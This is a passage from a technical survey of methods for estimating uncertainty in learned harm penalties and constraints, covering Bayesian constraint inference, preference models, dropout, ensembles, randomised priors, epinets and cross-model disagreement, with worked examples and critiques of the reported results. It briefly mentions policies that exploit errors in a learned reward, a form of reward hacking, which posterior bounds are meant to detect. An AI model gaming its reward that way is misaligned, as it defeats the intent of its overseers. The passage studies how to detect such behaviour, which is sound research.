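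More walks of the same kind can make the answer worse. After 100 walks, the probability that the study is forbidden rises to 86%. The formula assumes an expert who sometimes wastes moves, so if only the rug were forbidden, it would predict about two trips through the study per hundred walks. The absence of those trips therefore counts as evidence that the study is forbidden, even though a person who never takes pointless detours would produce the same data.

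*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* keeps only the constraint set with the highest likelihood. In the table, that set is "rug and study", and forbidding any other place the person never went would raise the likelihood or leave it unchanged. Without a term that favours fewer constraints, maximum likelihood forbids everything the expert didn't do.

The inference also depends on the task reward being correct. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming the reward is known. If the person walks around the rug because they like to look out of the window, and the reward has no term for the view, the posterior will assign 99.8% probability to a rule that doesn't exist.

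Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a learned constraint still rules out the behaviour in a new environment, while larger rewards there can outweigh a learned penalty. For example, a robot penalised 1 per move and 5 for crossing the rug will go around it if the detour adds 2 moves, but cross it if the detour adds 8. For a mild side effect, that may be what people want. A 2025 follow-up, *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examines whether one can embed constraints in the reward and use ordinary reward inference instead, which would bring constraint inference and reward inference closer together.

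### Sampling sets of constraints

If any cell of a ten-by-ten grid might be forbidden, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of forbidden cells. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) infer a posterior over constraints with a method called Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior without listing every candidate set.

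In its simplest form, the sampler starts from an arbitrary set of constraints and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding or removing one constraint. Assuming a uniform prior, it accepts any change that makes the demonstrations more probable, and accepts a change that makes them less probable with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. Over a long run, the share of steps spent at each set approaches that set's posterior probability.

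In the rug example, a sampler currently at "rug" would always accept a proposal to add the study and would accept a proposal to remove it again 95% of the time. It would accept a proposal to drop the rug only about once in 560 attempts. Almost all the samples therefore include the rug, and about half include the study.

The method of Papadimitriou and colleagues can learn from whole demonstrations, fragments or unconnected state-action pairs, and the expert need not be optimal. They report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods produced. The greater accuracy supports the method's best guess, but doesn't show that the posterior is wider where that guess is wrong. Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose using the posterior to plan cautiously and to choose which demonstrations to request.

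The main obstacle is that each proposal, like each term of Z(w) in inverse reward design, requires solving another planning problem. A later method for rewards, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), extends this kind of sampling to continuous environments. Variational inference takes less computation because it fits a distribution whose shape is chosen in advance, while sampling assumes no shape and, with enough computation, draws from the true posterior. The paper reports that the extra computation led to better imitation of the expert. Most of that computation happens during learning, and choosing an action afterwards took less than a millisecond.

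### Preferences and the last layer of a network

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid the repeated planning by learning from comparisons between demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian REX (reward extrapolation), takes a set of demonstrations and a list of pairs, each marked to show which demonstration is better. A person can supply the comparisons, or a program can generate them, for example by adding noise to demonstrations to make them worse.

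A neural network first learns to summarise each video frame as a short vector of features φ(s), by training on tasks whose answers come from the videos themselves. The method then freezes every layer but the last, so the reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s). If Φᵢ is the sum of the features over demonstration i, the probability that demonstration j beats demonstration i is

P(j beats i | w) = exp(β w · Φⱼ) / (exp(β w · Φᵢ) + exp(β w · Φⱼ))

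This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. The sums Φ stay the same as w changes, so testing a new w takes a few multiplications and no planning. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in five minutes on a laptop.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games, where the agent saw demonstrations but never the score. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an earlier version, used five games. The resulting agents played as well as or better than agents from leading methods that learn a single reward. One can also use the samples to judge a policy before using it, by computing its total reward under each sampled w and taking a low value, such as the one that 95% of the samples exceed. A policy that exploits an error in the learned reward may look good on average but poor by this measure, and Brown and colleagues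 present evidence that such bounds help detect reward hacking.

The method modelled entire game rewards, but the same calculation could apply to a penalty with weights on features such as broken vases. The posterior covers only the last layer, so it excludes uncertainty about the features. If the compared demonstrations don't differ on a feature, they also provide no information about its weight, because the likelihood depends only on the difference Φⱼ − Φᵢ.

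Comparisons are also better at showing that something is bad than how bad it is. If two clips are identical except that the robot breaks a vase in one, and β is 1, the model gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the intact vase when the penalty is 1, 99.3% when it is 5, and 99.995% when it is 10. One comparison can hardly distinguish a penalty of 5 from one of 100. To estimate the size, people must also compare breaking the vase with another bad outcome. If they still prefer the clip with the intact vase when it takes ten extra moves, the penalty for breaking the vase is probably larger than the penalty for ten moves.

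*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from demonstrations that a person has sorted into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The person also states roughly how far apart the groups are. The model subtracts a corresponding margin m from the better demonstration's score before comparing it with the worse one's, so a penalty explains the preference well only if it scores the better demonstration higher by about m or more.

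This is close to learning a side-effect penalty, because the model adds unknown penalties to a known task reward. Each feature has an on-off variable for whether it is a constraint and a weight for how severe it is. The sampler flips one variable or adds random noise to one weight, again without planning. In one test, a point moves across a plane towards a goal past two forbidden regions with true penalties of 10 and 100, and the method has to recover both penalties from grouped demonstrations. Papadimitriou and Brown report that the method estimates penalties more accurately than earlier methods.

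The method has two limitations as a source of uncertainty estimates. The size of the penalties depends partly on the margins, which the designer tunes until the learned rewards match the stated gaps between groups. Also, although the algorithm samples from a posterior, it returns only the most probable values, so the planner receives a single penalty for each feature and no indication of how well the data support it.

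### Constraints at a chosen level of confidence

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues do pass uncertainty on to the planner. The user supplies demonstrations and a confidence level λ, such as 90%, and the method is designed to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ.

Let φ be the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe (unrelated to the features φ above). The method represents its uncertainty about φ with a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1. If the distribution's two parameters are one plus the number of safe examples and one plus the number of unsafe examples, it describes what can be inferred about φ from those examples. The planner uses the value that φ exceeds with probability λ, rather than the average value of φ. The values below assume all the examples are safe.

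| Similar safe examples | Average φ | Value at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The cost is one minus the value of φ in use. With no similar examples, the average cost is 0.5 and the cost at 90% confidence is 0.9, but the two are almost equal after 98 examples. A cautious penalty should respond to missing data this way. This approach also separates disagreement among people, which φ describes, from the learner's uncertainty about φ.

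In the real method, a neural network compares the new trajectory with each demonstration and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which serve as fractional counts of safe and unsafe examples. An unfamiliar trajectory gets a strict constraint only if the network scores it as unlike the demonstrations.

λ is also less meaningful than it appears, because the training objective is the earlier likelihood with φ replaced by the Beta distribution's value at confidence λ. The distribution affects the likelihood only through this value, so a fully flexible network could reach the same best fit with λ at 30% or 90% by outputting different distributions. Any effect of λ must come from limits on the network and its training, such as the cap on how much each demonstration can contribute.

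λ did have an effect in practice, as Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues found with five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, each with a boundary it must not cross. In the Blocked Walker environment, they trained with 150 demonstrations at confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and higher confidence led to fewer violations and lower rewards. At 80% confidence, the robot broke the constraint in under 20% of runs whether it had 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and its rewards rose with the number of demonstrations. At 70% confidence, the violation rate was below 30% in every environment except Biased Pendulum.

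Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues treat these violation rates as confirmation of the confidence level, but the rates don't measure whether the learned constraint is strict enough. A robot can stay within the true boundary under a constraint that is too loose if it gains nothing by crossing, and noise can push it across even when the constraint is strict enough. In Biased Pendulum, the permitted zone with the highest reward is 0.005 units wide and ends at the boundary, while the noise in each step has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the failure there may be weak evidence about the learned constraint.

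A more direct test measured expected calibration error on 250 safe and 250 unsafe simulated trajectories per environment. The method was better calibrated than a variational baseline in four environments and about equally calibrated in Biased Pendulum. The baseline and the test environments come from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The test used only the training environments, so it did not measure calibration under a change such as a new object. The experts were programs trained with the true constraints, except in a highway task based on recordings of human drivers.

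### Dropout, and training a network to report less uncertainty

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimate epistemic uncertainty using dropout, which requires less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step. If dropout stays on after training, the network produces a slightly different output each time it processes the same input. Treating these outputs as samples from a posterior gives a rough measure of uncertainty from a single network.

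How rough the approximation is depends on the network. Consider a linear model that drops each input with probability 1/2 and doubles the rest to compensate. If only one indicator is on and its weight is w, the output is either 0 or 2w, with variance w². With weights of 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, the variances are 0.01 and 0.04. The indicator for lava was never on in training, so its weight stays at its starting value. If that value is 0, the variance is also 0. In the same situation, the exact posterior in the previous section gave lava a hundred times the variance of dirt. Deep networks are more complicated, but the example shows that dropout need not give higher uncertainty where data are missing.

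Xu and Liu's method, UAICRL, uses demonstrations and a known reward to train a network that predicts the probability p that a state and action are allowed. The cost is 1 − p. They measure epistemic uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with dropout and computing the mutual information, using the entropy formula from the first section (total minus aleatoric).

The training objective then tries to make this quantity small on trajectories outside the data. Xu and Liu drop the total uncertainty from the formula on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the network's parameters, which leaves

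fit to the demonstrations + α × average of H(p) on unfamiliar trajectories

where α sets the weight of the second term. (When one estimates the total from the same network's predictions, it does depend on the parameters, so dropping it is an approximation.) Maximising this objective rewards each dropout sample for being unsure about unfamiliar trajectories.

Suppose two samples give an unfamiliar trajectory a 0.01 and a 0.99 chance of being allowed. The average is 0.5, the cost is 0.5, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.92 bits. Training that increases the average entropy pushes both predictions towards 0.5. If they reach it, the average and the cost are still 0.5, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0. The network has learned nothing about whether the trajectory is allowed. The uncertainty has moved into the aleatoric term, so a robot that asks for help when epistemic uncertainty is high would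 no longer ask.

The extra term could still make the agent safer. The experiments cap total cost close to zero (0.00000001), so even a moderate predicted cost counts as a violation. Pushing predictions towards 0.5 raises the cost of anything new that the network wrongly classifies as allowed with high confidence. It also lowers the cost of anything new that the network correctly classifies as forbidden with high confidence, but usually not below the cap. The term would therefore make the agent cautious about unfamiliar trajectories by default, without helping the network distinguish allowed ones from forbidden ones.

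Xu and Liu also generate extra training data. A generative model learns from the expert's trajectories to produce new ones, and is rewarded when they end in the final state of a recorded demonstration. A second model does the same with the agent's trajectories. UAICRL labels everything from the expert's model as allowed and everything from the agent's model as not allowed, and no person checks these labels. If the expert walked around the rug to reach the kitchen, a generated path that reaches the kitchen across the rug would still be labelled allowed, and the network would become more confident in that label although the expert never crossed the rug.

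UAICRL's results were good overall, but less uniform than the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms other baselines" suggests. The table gives the share of runs that broke the constraint in five noisy MuJoCo environments, averaged over four random seeds.

| Environment | UAICRL | Best of four baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 |
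| Swimmer | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Pendulum | 0.52 | 0.87 |

UAICRL also collected the highest rewards in all five. On three small grids where 1% of actions were random, its violation rates were 0.13, 0.09 and 0.34, compared with 0.33, 0.19 and 0.45 for the best baseline on each grid.

The ablations give only indirect evidence of whether the costs are correct where the reported uncertainty is low. Xu and Liu tested one version without data generation and another without the part that handles randomness in the environment. Both versions generally beat the baselines in most of the MuJoCo environments, and the full method generally did best. Neither version isolates the effect of the entropy term, and Xu and Liu measured rewards and violations instead of errors in the predicted cost.

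Maps of the learned constraints on the grids come closer to testing accuracy. An earlier method marked some free cells as forbidden, but UAICRL with generated trajectories did not. Xu and Liu conclude that the costs became more accurate, which reduced epistemic uncertainty. The maps support greater accuracy on those grids, but they compare UAICRL with a method that differs in several ways, and they don't show whether the remaining errors had high mutual information. Treating unvisited cells as free was correct there because the cells happened to be free. A useful test of a learned penalty would compare predicted and true harm on unfamiliar trajectories, with and without the entropy term, but these experiments don't include one.

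### A language model as the source of the prior

When the demonstrations contain nothing about an object, the result depends on the prior, and the priors described so far contain no knowledge of laptops or knives. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues, 2025) gets this knowledge from ChatGPT, which listed 338 categories of objects found in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages, and rated about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe together) to 5 (safe together). A cup of water and a laptop, for example, should get a low rating.

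The demonstrations are seven short videos of a person carrying one object around another. A small network learns from them how close people are willing to bring each kind of object to each other kind. For two objects at distance d, the method computes

safety score = g(d) × h

where g(d) is the share of the safe distances that are below d, and h is the language model's probability that the pair is safe at all. The robot stays far enough away to keep the score above a threshold, and risk is higher where the score is lower. This is a model of harm between pairs of objects, and one could use it as a side-effect penalty by charging the robot for the risk along its path.

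Chen and colleagues compared the robot's paths with those of two learned control policies and a person steering the arm, in 16 experiments with 14 raters. Of 224 ratings per method, the risk model received the top rating 134 times, the person 62 times, and the two learned policies 13 and 14 times. The risk model and the person were nearly equal when the top two ratings were combined, at 196 and 191. The risk model may have received more top ratings because the raters liked wide clearances. The method also worked for some objects, such as a drone, that appeared in neither the videos nor the language model's list.

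Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the prior does not necessarily match human judgement. The consequences depend on the direction of the error. If h is 0 for a harmless pair, the score is 0 at every distance, whatever the demonstrations contain. Chen and colleagues soften this by replacing h with

1 − exp(−0.5 d) × (1 − h)

where d is in metres. A prior of 0 then becomes about 0.10 at 20 centimetres and 0.39 at one metre. Since g(d) cannot exceed 1, the score still cannot exceed the softened prior. With the threshold of 0.1 that they used for planning, the robot would keep at least 21 centimetres away from the harmless object even after a thousand videos of people passing closer.

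A full Bayesian update can raise the score above the prior because it divides by the overall probability of being within distance d. Chen and colleagues leave out this probability because estimating it would require examples of unsafe behaviour, and they justify the omission by assuming that the probability does not depend on which objects are involved.

If the language model instead rates a dangerous pair as completely safe, h is 1 and the score depends only on g(d). Videos of people keeping their distance from that pair could correct the error. But the prior is meant for pairs that the videos do not cover, and for those pairs g(d) is extrapolated from seven demonstrated interactions.

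The experiments did not include deliberately wrong priors, so they don't measure how often either error occurs. The method would also give little warning of either error. Although it uses a Bayesian formula, it outputs a single score with no spread, so a middling value could reflect a moderately risky pair or a guess by the language model. When an object on camera is outside the 338 categories, the prior uses the ratings of the most similar-looking category, and the score gives no sign of the substitution.

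## Ensembles and disagreement between models

A single score, like the one Chen and colleagues' robot computes for a pair of objects, doesn't show how far to trust it. A simple way to estimate this is to compare several models, as in the first section. Such a group is an ensemble, and the spread of its outputs on one input is its disagreement. Labels should make all the models give roughly the same answer on familiar inputs, while their answers on unfamiliar inputs can differ. But the models can also agree on an unfamiliar input, so low disagreement doesn't guarantee that a score is reliable.

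### Building an ensemble of penalty models

To build an ensemble, one trains the same network several times on one set of labelled states and actions, changing something random each time. The simplest change is to the initial weights. One can also shuffle the order of the examples, or give each model its own bootstrap sample of n examples drawn with replacement from the original n. Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the examples and repeats some of the others.

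The average of the models' outputs becomes the predicted penalty, and a measure of spread becomes the uncertainty. If model k predicts cₖ and the average over K models is c̄, the standard deviation is

s = √( Σ (cₖ − c̄)² / (K − 1) )

The range (largest prediction minus smallest) is simpler, but it depends on only two of the models and tends to grow as models are added. If the models output probabilities of harm instead of penalties, one can use the mutual information, which is the epistemic part of the entropy formula in the first section.

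*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used something close to a learned penalty, but its network predicted a person's approval rather than harm. The person watched replays of the Atari games Bowling and Skiing and marked states and actions as good or bad. The network learned to predict these marks, and the agent received a small bonus, added to the game's reward, when the network predicted approval. To save computation, the ensemble's models shared their early layers and differed only in their final layers, called heads, with ten heads for actions and ten for states. Each head started from different random weights and trained on a different random subset of the feedback. Confidence was 1 minus the standard deviation of the heads' predictions, and the agent got the bonus only if confidence was above a threshold.

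The agent averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing. In Bowling, the agent did better with ten heads than with one, five or twenty, and with one head it scored below the expert. The best thresholds discarded about 3% of the action predictions and 15% of the state predictions. These results suggest that ignoring predictions on which the heads disagree is useful. But Xiao and colleagues measured game scores, which don't show whether the discarded predictions were wrong more often than the rest.

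Two details of FRESH would need to change for a penalty. The first is that it adds nothing to the reward when the heads disagree. That is cautious for a bonus, but a robot that dropped every disputed penalty would get no penalty for breaking the objects it was least sure about. The second is how it measures disagreement about actions. Each head votes for the best action, and FRESH takes the standard deviation of the votes' index numbers. Those numbers are arbitrary, so heads that are evenly split between opposite actions can still count as confident. If we number Bowling's four actions in the order the paper lists them (no action, up, down, fire), an even split of ten heads between "up" and "down" gives a standard deviation of 0.53, which is below the threshold of 1 and so counts as confident. An even split between "no action" and "fire" gives 1.58, which doesn't. Penalties don't have this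 problem, because the difference between a penalty of 2 and one of 9 is a real difference in size.

### Five penalties for three objects

Suppose five models estimate the penalty for breaking each of three objects in a new house: a vase much like those in the training data, a lamp unlike anything in that data, and a fragile paper sculpture. The true penalty is 10 for each object.

| Object | Five predicted penalties | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
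|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar vase | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar lamp | 1, 9, 2, 10, 3 | 5 | 4.18 | 9 |
| Paper sculpture | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 |

The ensemble works as intended on the first two. For the lamp, the mean is wrong by 5, but the standard deviation is about six times the vase's, so a robot that checks the standard deviation has good reason to ask or keep away from the lamp.

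The ensemble's spread gives no warning about the sculpture. The mean prediction is wrong by 9.8, or about 22 standard deviations, yet the spread is the smallest of the three. Any threshold low enough to flag the sculpture would also flag the familiar vase. Mutual information fails to flag the sculpture too. If each model's predicted penalty counts as certain harm at 5 or more and as certainly harmless below 5, mutual information is 0.97 bits for the lamp and 0 for the vase and the sculpture.

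Fixing this by adding models of the same kind takes many training runs. If one run in a hundred produces a model that recognises the sculpture as fragile, an ensemble of five has a 5% chance of containing such a model, and an ensemble of a hundred has a 63% chance. Even when the larger ensemble contains one, a single prediction of 10 among 99 zeros gives a standard deviation of only 1.

### Why models agree when they are wrong

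The most obvious cause is that the models share their data. Bootstrap samples are all drawn from the same training set, so if it has no paper sculptures, neither does any sample. Resampling can reveal that a prediction depends on one or two examples. If the training set had one labelled sculpture, the chance that all five samples included it would be about 10%, and the models trained without it might well disagree with the others.

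Labelling errors work the same way. Some of the samples will leave out a single mislabelled example, but if ten examples share a mistake, the chance that a given sample leaves out all ten is about 1 in 20,000. Five models trained on Anand and Saisubramanian's disapproval labels, which overstate the harm to a vase on a carpet, would all repeat the error, and their agreement would show only that they had learned the labelling convention.

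A shared trunk is a third cause. If the trunk produces nearly the same features for a picture of the sculpture as for a picture of a cushion, every head gets nearly the same input for both, and heads that agree about cushions will agree about the sculpture. This is the laptop problem from the first section, except that the designer chose the vase and carpet indicators by hand, while a trunk learns during training which differences to discard. Separate networks that start from the same pretrained model only partly avoid this problem, because they inherit that model's features.

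The last cause would remain even with separate networks and correct labels. Suppose that in the training house every breakable object was shiny and every sturdy one was matte. "Shiny things break" and "fragile things break" then fit the labels equally well. This is underspecification, where many models fit the training data but differ on other inputs. It should in principle produce disagreement, because some models could learn one rule and some the other, but Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that each member of an ensemble has the same bias towards simple rules. All five models may learn the rule about shine and so agree, wrongly, that paper won't break because it isn't shiny.

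Lee and colleagues give a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier can learn to rely on the drain and then do worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. An ensemble of classifiers that all relied on the drain would agree in labeling these patients healthy.

### Confidence far from the training data

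A common type of neural network becomes more confident as its inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Such a network is piecewise affine. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take some input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one never comes back to it, and since there are finitely many, the line eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the score for class k is

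α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed for that region. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the class m with the largest vₘ · x gets

P(m) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α (vₖ − vₘ) · x + aₖ − aₘ))

with the sum running over the other classes. Each (vₖ − vₘ) · x is negative, so as α grows every term in the sum shrinks to 0 and the probability goes to 1. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest slope. That happens in almost no directions, as long as no two classes have identical slopes throughout a region.

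For example, if the score for "harmless" exceeds the score for "harmful" by 0.5α, the classifier's confidence in "harmless" rises from 62% at α = 1 to 92% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 20, without any further training.

Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until ordinary classifiers were 99.9% confident in some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Pixel values have an upper limit, so most images scaled this far are no longer valid, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. But when they forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

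The result depends on the architecture. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training points, provably assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. Training a ReLU network to give low-confidence predictions on noise images cut the share of overconfident predictions within the valid range to between 0% and 50%, depending on the data set. This training can't remove the overconfidence at larger distances, since the proof still applies there.

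The theorem implies less about disagreement than it might seem to, because it covers one classifier at a time and doesn't determine which class that classifier predicts. Far enough from the training data, every member of an ensemble is certain of some class. If some are certain of harm and others of no harm, disagreement is as large as it can be, and if they all predict the same class, it is zero. The ensemble is then effectively a vote. If each of five models had an independent 80% chance of predicting "harmless", they would be unanimous 33% of the time, and the shared causes above make unanimity more likely than that.

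The theorem doesn't apply to a model that predicts a penalty directly, because such a model has no softmax, but the first half of the proof does. Along the line, each model's prediction still eventually becomes linear, and unless the slopes are equal, the gaps between the predictions keep growing, as one would want from an uncertainty estimate. However, a penalty can't be negative, and if the designer enforces this by replacing negative outputs with 0, all the models whose lines slope downward eventually predict exactly 0. If all five models slope downward, they end up with no disagreement, much as with the sculpture.

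An input can also be novel without being distant in this sense. A photograph of the sculpture has ordinary pixel values and may lie well within the range of the training images. If it does, the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the models can still be wrong about it.

### Random priors and epinets

If ordinary training doesn't make the models differ, the designer can build in a difference. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each model a second network with fixed random weights. The model's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the first network so that the sum fits the data. Where there are data, each model learns to cancel its own random function, and the models agree. Elsewhere the random functions remain, so the models' predictions differ.

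Osband and colleagues were motivated by the problem of exploration. If an agent has seen only zero rewards, the members of its bootstrap ensemble may all predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to explore. Their models predicted the total future reward of actions, but an ensemble of penalty models trained mostly on harmless actions could also predict zero everywhere.

In linear models with Gaussian noise, the method reproduces the exact posterior. In the lava example from the second section, each model draws a random prior weight with variance 1, adds fresh noise of variance 1 to each label, and trains its correction with a penalty on large values. For a terrain with n labels, its final weight is

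(prior weight + sum of the noisy labels) / (n + 1)

Across the ensemble, the numerator has variance 1 + n, so the weight has variance (1 + n)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1). This matches the exact posterior, including for lava, which has no labels. An ordinary ensemble trained with the same penalty on large weights would shrink the lava weight to 0 in every model, giving an uncertainty estimate of 0.

There is no such guarantee for deep networks. The method assumes that the trained part cancels the random function only where it should. If the network represents the sculpture much like a cushion, what it learns from cushions will cancel the random function for the sculpture too. The method also assumes the designer has chosen a sensible scale, because random functions that vary by 0.01 would be negligible next to penalties of 5 and 10. The random functions contain no information about harm, so harmless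 novelties also trigger warnings. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2023) designs the fixed networks to be as different as possible and reports faster learning than with random ones on control and exploration tasks.

Training many full networks is expensive, and an epinet gets a similar effect by adding a small network to a single large one. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, write the output as

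f(x, z) = base(x) + learned(φ(x), z) + prior(φ(x), z)

The base is an ordinary trained network, frozen while the epinet trains. φ(x) contains the base network's last-layer features and the input. Training changes only the epinet's learned part, while its prior part stays fixed, as with randomised priors. The new element is z, a list of random numbers. Each draw of z gives a different set of predictions, so it acts as one member of an ensemble. For an image classifier, Lu and colleagues average the predictions over 1,000 draws.

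Keeping z fixed across several inputs shows how their uncertainties are connected. Suppose half the draws of z give each of two identical laptops a 0.99 chance of harm, and the other half give each a 0.01 chance. Each laptop then has a 50% chance of harm, but the chance of harm to both is 49%, compared with 25% if the outcomes were independent. The robot could therefore ask about one laptop and infer the answer for the other.

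An epinet relies on the features and the fixed part together to distinguish new inputs from old ones in a relevant way. Lu and colleagues found that their epinet was far from solving distribution shift when trained in the standard way, and they suggest that it needs a stronger prior about unfamiliar inputs.

### Training models to disagree

Randomised priors make models differ without regard to what the robot will encounter. If unlabelled pictures of the new house are available, training can aim the differences at them. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, puts several heads on a shared trunk and trains every head to fit the labels. It also trains each pair of heads to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled inputs, by minimising the mutual information between them. (This is mutual information between two heads' predictions, a different quantity from the uncertainty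 measure above.)

Training heads to be independent works better than rewarding disagreement. A head could disagree with another on every new input by computing the same answer and reversing it, without learning a new rule. Two heads that always give opposite answers have as much mutual information as two that always agree, so DivDis, which penalizes mutual information, discourages both.

In the house example, the unlabelled pictures might include the paper sculpture and a steel kettle. One head could keep the rule about shine, and the other could learn about fragility, which also fits the labels and would reduce the mutual information. The two would disagree on both objects. A person then labels the inputs with the most disagreement, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. In image tasks where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis did better with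 4 new labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. These tests measured the accuracy of the chosen head, not how well the disagreement works as an uncertainty estimate.

The method assumes that the training data are underspecified and that the unlabelled inputs resemble those the robot will meet. If the unlabelled pictures contain no sculptures, nothing trains the heads to disagree about sculptures. Lee and colleagues also assume that training and use mix the same kinds of cases in different proportions. A completely new kind of object would violate this assumption. Because the heads share a trunk, they can disagree only because of differences that it preserves, although training the trunk along with the heads puts some pressure on it to preserve useful ones.

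The disagreement rate also doesn't give the probability of error. Two independent heads that each label half of the objects harmful will disagree on 50% of them, and two that each label 5% harmful will disagree on 9.5%, whatever the true chance of error. If both heads were right about every object, they would agree completely, which is the worst outcome under the training objective. A robot could therefore use this disagreement, at most, to rank which objects to ask about.

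D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), likewise trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on a separate set of out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data). The paper reports better uncertainty estimates but warns against choosing the second set badly. If telling the two sets apart is easier than learning a different rule, a model will disagree by telling them apart. For instance, if all the out-of-distribution pictures came from a different camera, a model could detect the camera and reverse its answers on those pictures, so the disagreement would reflect only the change of camera.

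### Models from different families

A more direct way to avoid shared mistakes is to use models that different developers trained on different data. Two 2026 studies tested this with language models. Neither modelled penalties, but both looked at the failure in the sculpture example, where outputs agree but are wrong.

In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) used programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, sampling six programs per problem and grouping those that produced identical outputs on every test. Among the easy problems where at least three programs were wrong, five or more made the same mistake in 31% of cases for the model GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. That share fell to about 6% when they took three programs from each model instead. In one problem, all three Qwen programs left out the final element when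 counting steps, while the GLM programs mistakenly numbered the positions in the opposite direction, so samples from either model alone would have suggested little uncertainty.

It is less clear that mixing families improves the uncertainty score overall. Wei and colleagues also measured the correlation between correctness and the entropy over groups of programs, where a value closer to −1 is better.

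| First model + partner | Same family? | First alone | Partner alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B + GLM4-9B | No | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B + Qwen3-Coder-30B | No | −0.60 | −0.67 | −0.71 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B + gpt-oss-120B | No | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B + Qwen3-8B | Yes | −0.69 | −0.67 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B + Qwen3-8B | Yes | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120B + gpt-oss-20B | Yes | −0.68 | −0.60 | −0.67 |

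The paper compares each pair with its first model, and two of the mixed pairs gain the most by that measure. Only one mixed pair noticeably outperforms the better of its two members, and same-family pairs do about as well. This comparison is rough because each score relates to the correctness of a different set of programs. So the evidence that different families make different mistakes is stronger than the evidence that mixing them improves the ranking.

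In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies on ten tasks in question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. They measured how much more a model's answers resembled one another than they resembled the other models' answers. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, this gap was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Taking more samples from the same model didn't give the same benefit as using other models. On a set of trivia questions, a wrong answer from Mistral-7B had a 76% chance of scoring as more uncertain than a right one with twenty samples from Mistral alone, and an 87% chance with one sample from each of the five models. Copies of a single model with random noise in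 their weights helped less overall than models from other families.

Disagreement between families was a poor signal by itself on several tasks. Averaged over the five models, it separated wrong answers from right ones 77% of the time on questions about a conversation, but only 53% of the time on school mathematics and on summarisation, where 50% is chance. This is partly because a text has many good summaries, so models can differ without any being wrong. Penalties have a similar problem where people disagree about what counts as harm.

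Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar pretraining data can still make the same mistake. Penalty models could also share mistakes because the designer would probably train them all on the same few human labels. Models from different families would have different trunks and pretraining, but if the labelers marked the paper sculpture as harmless, every model that fits their labels would rate it harmless too.

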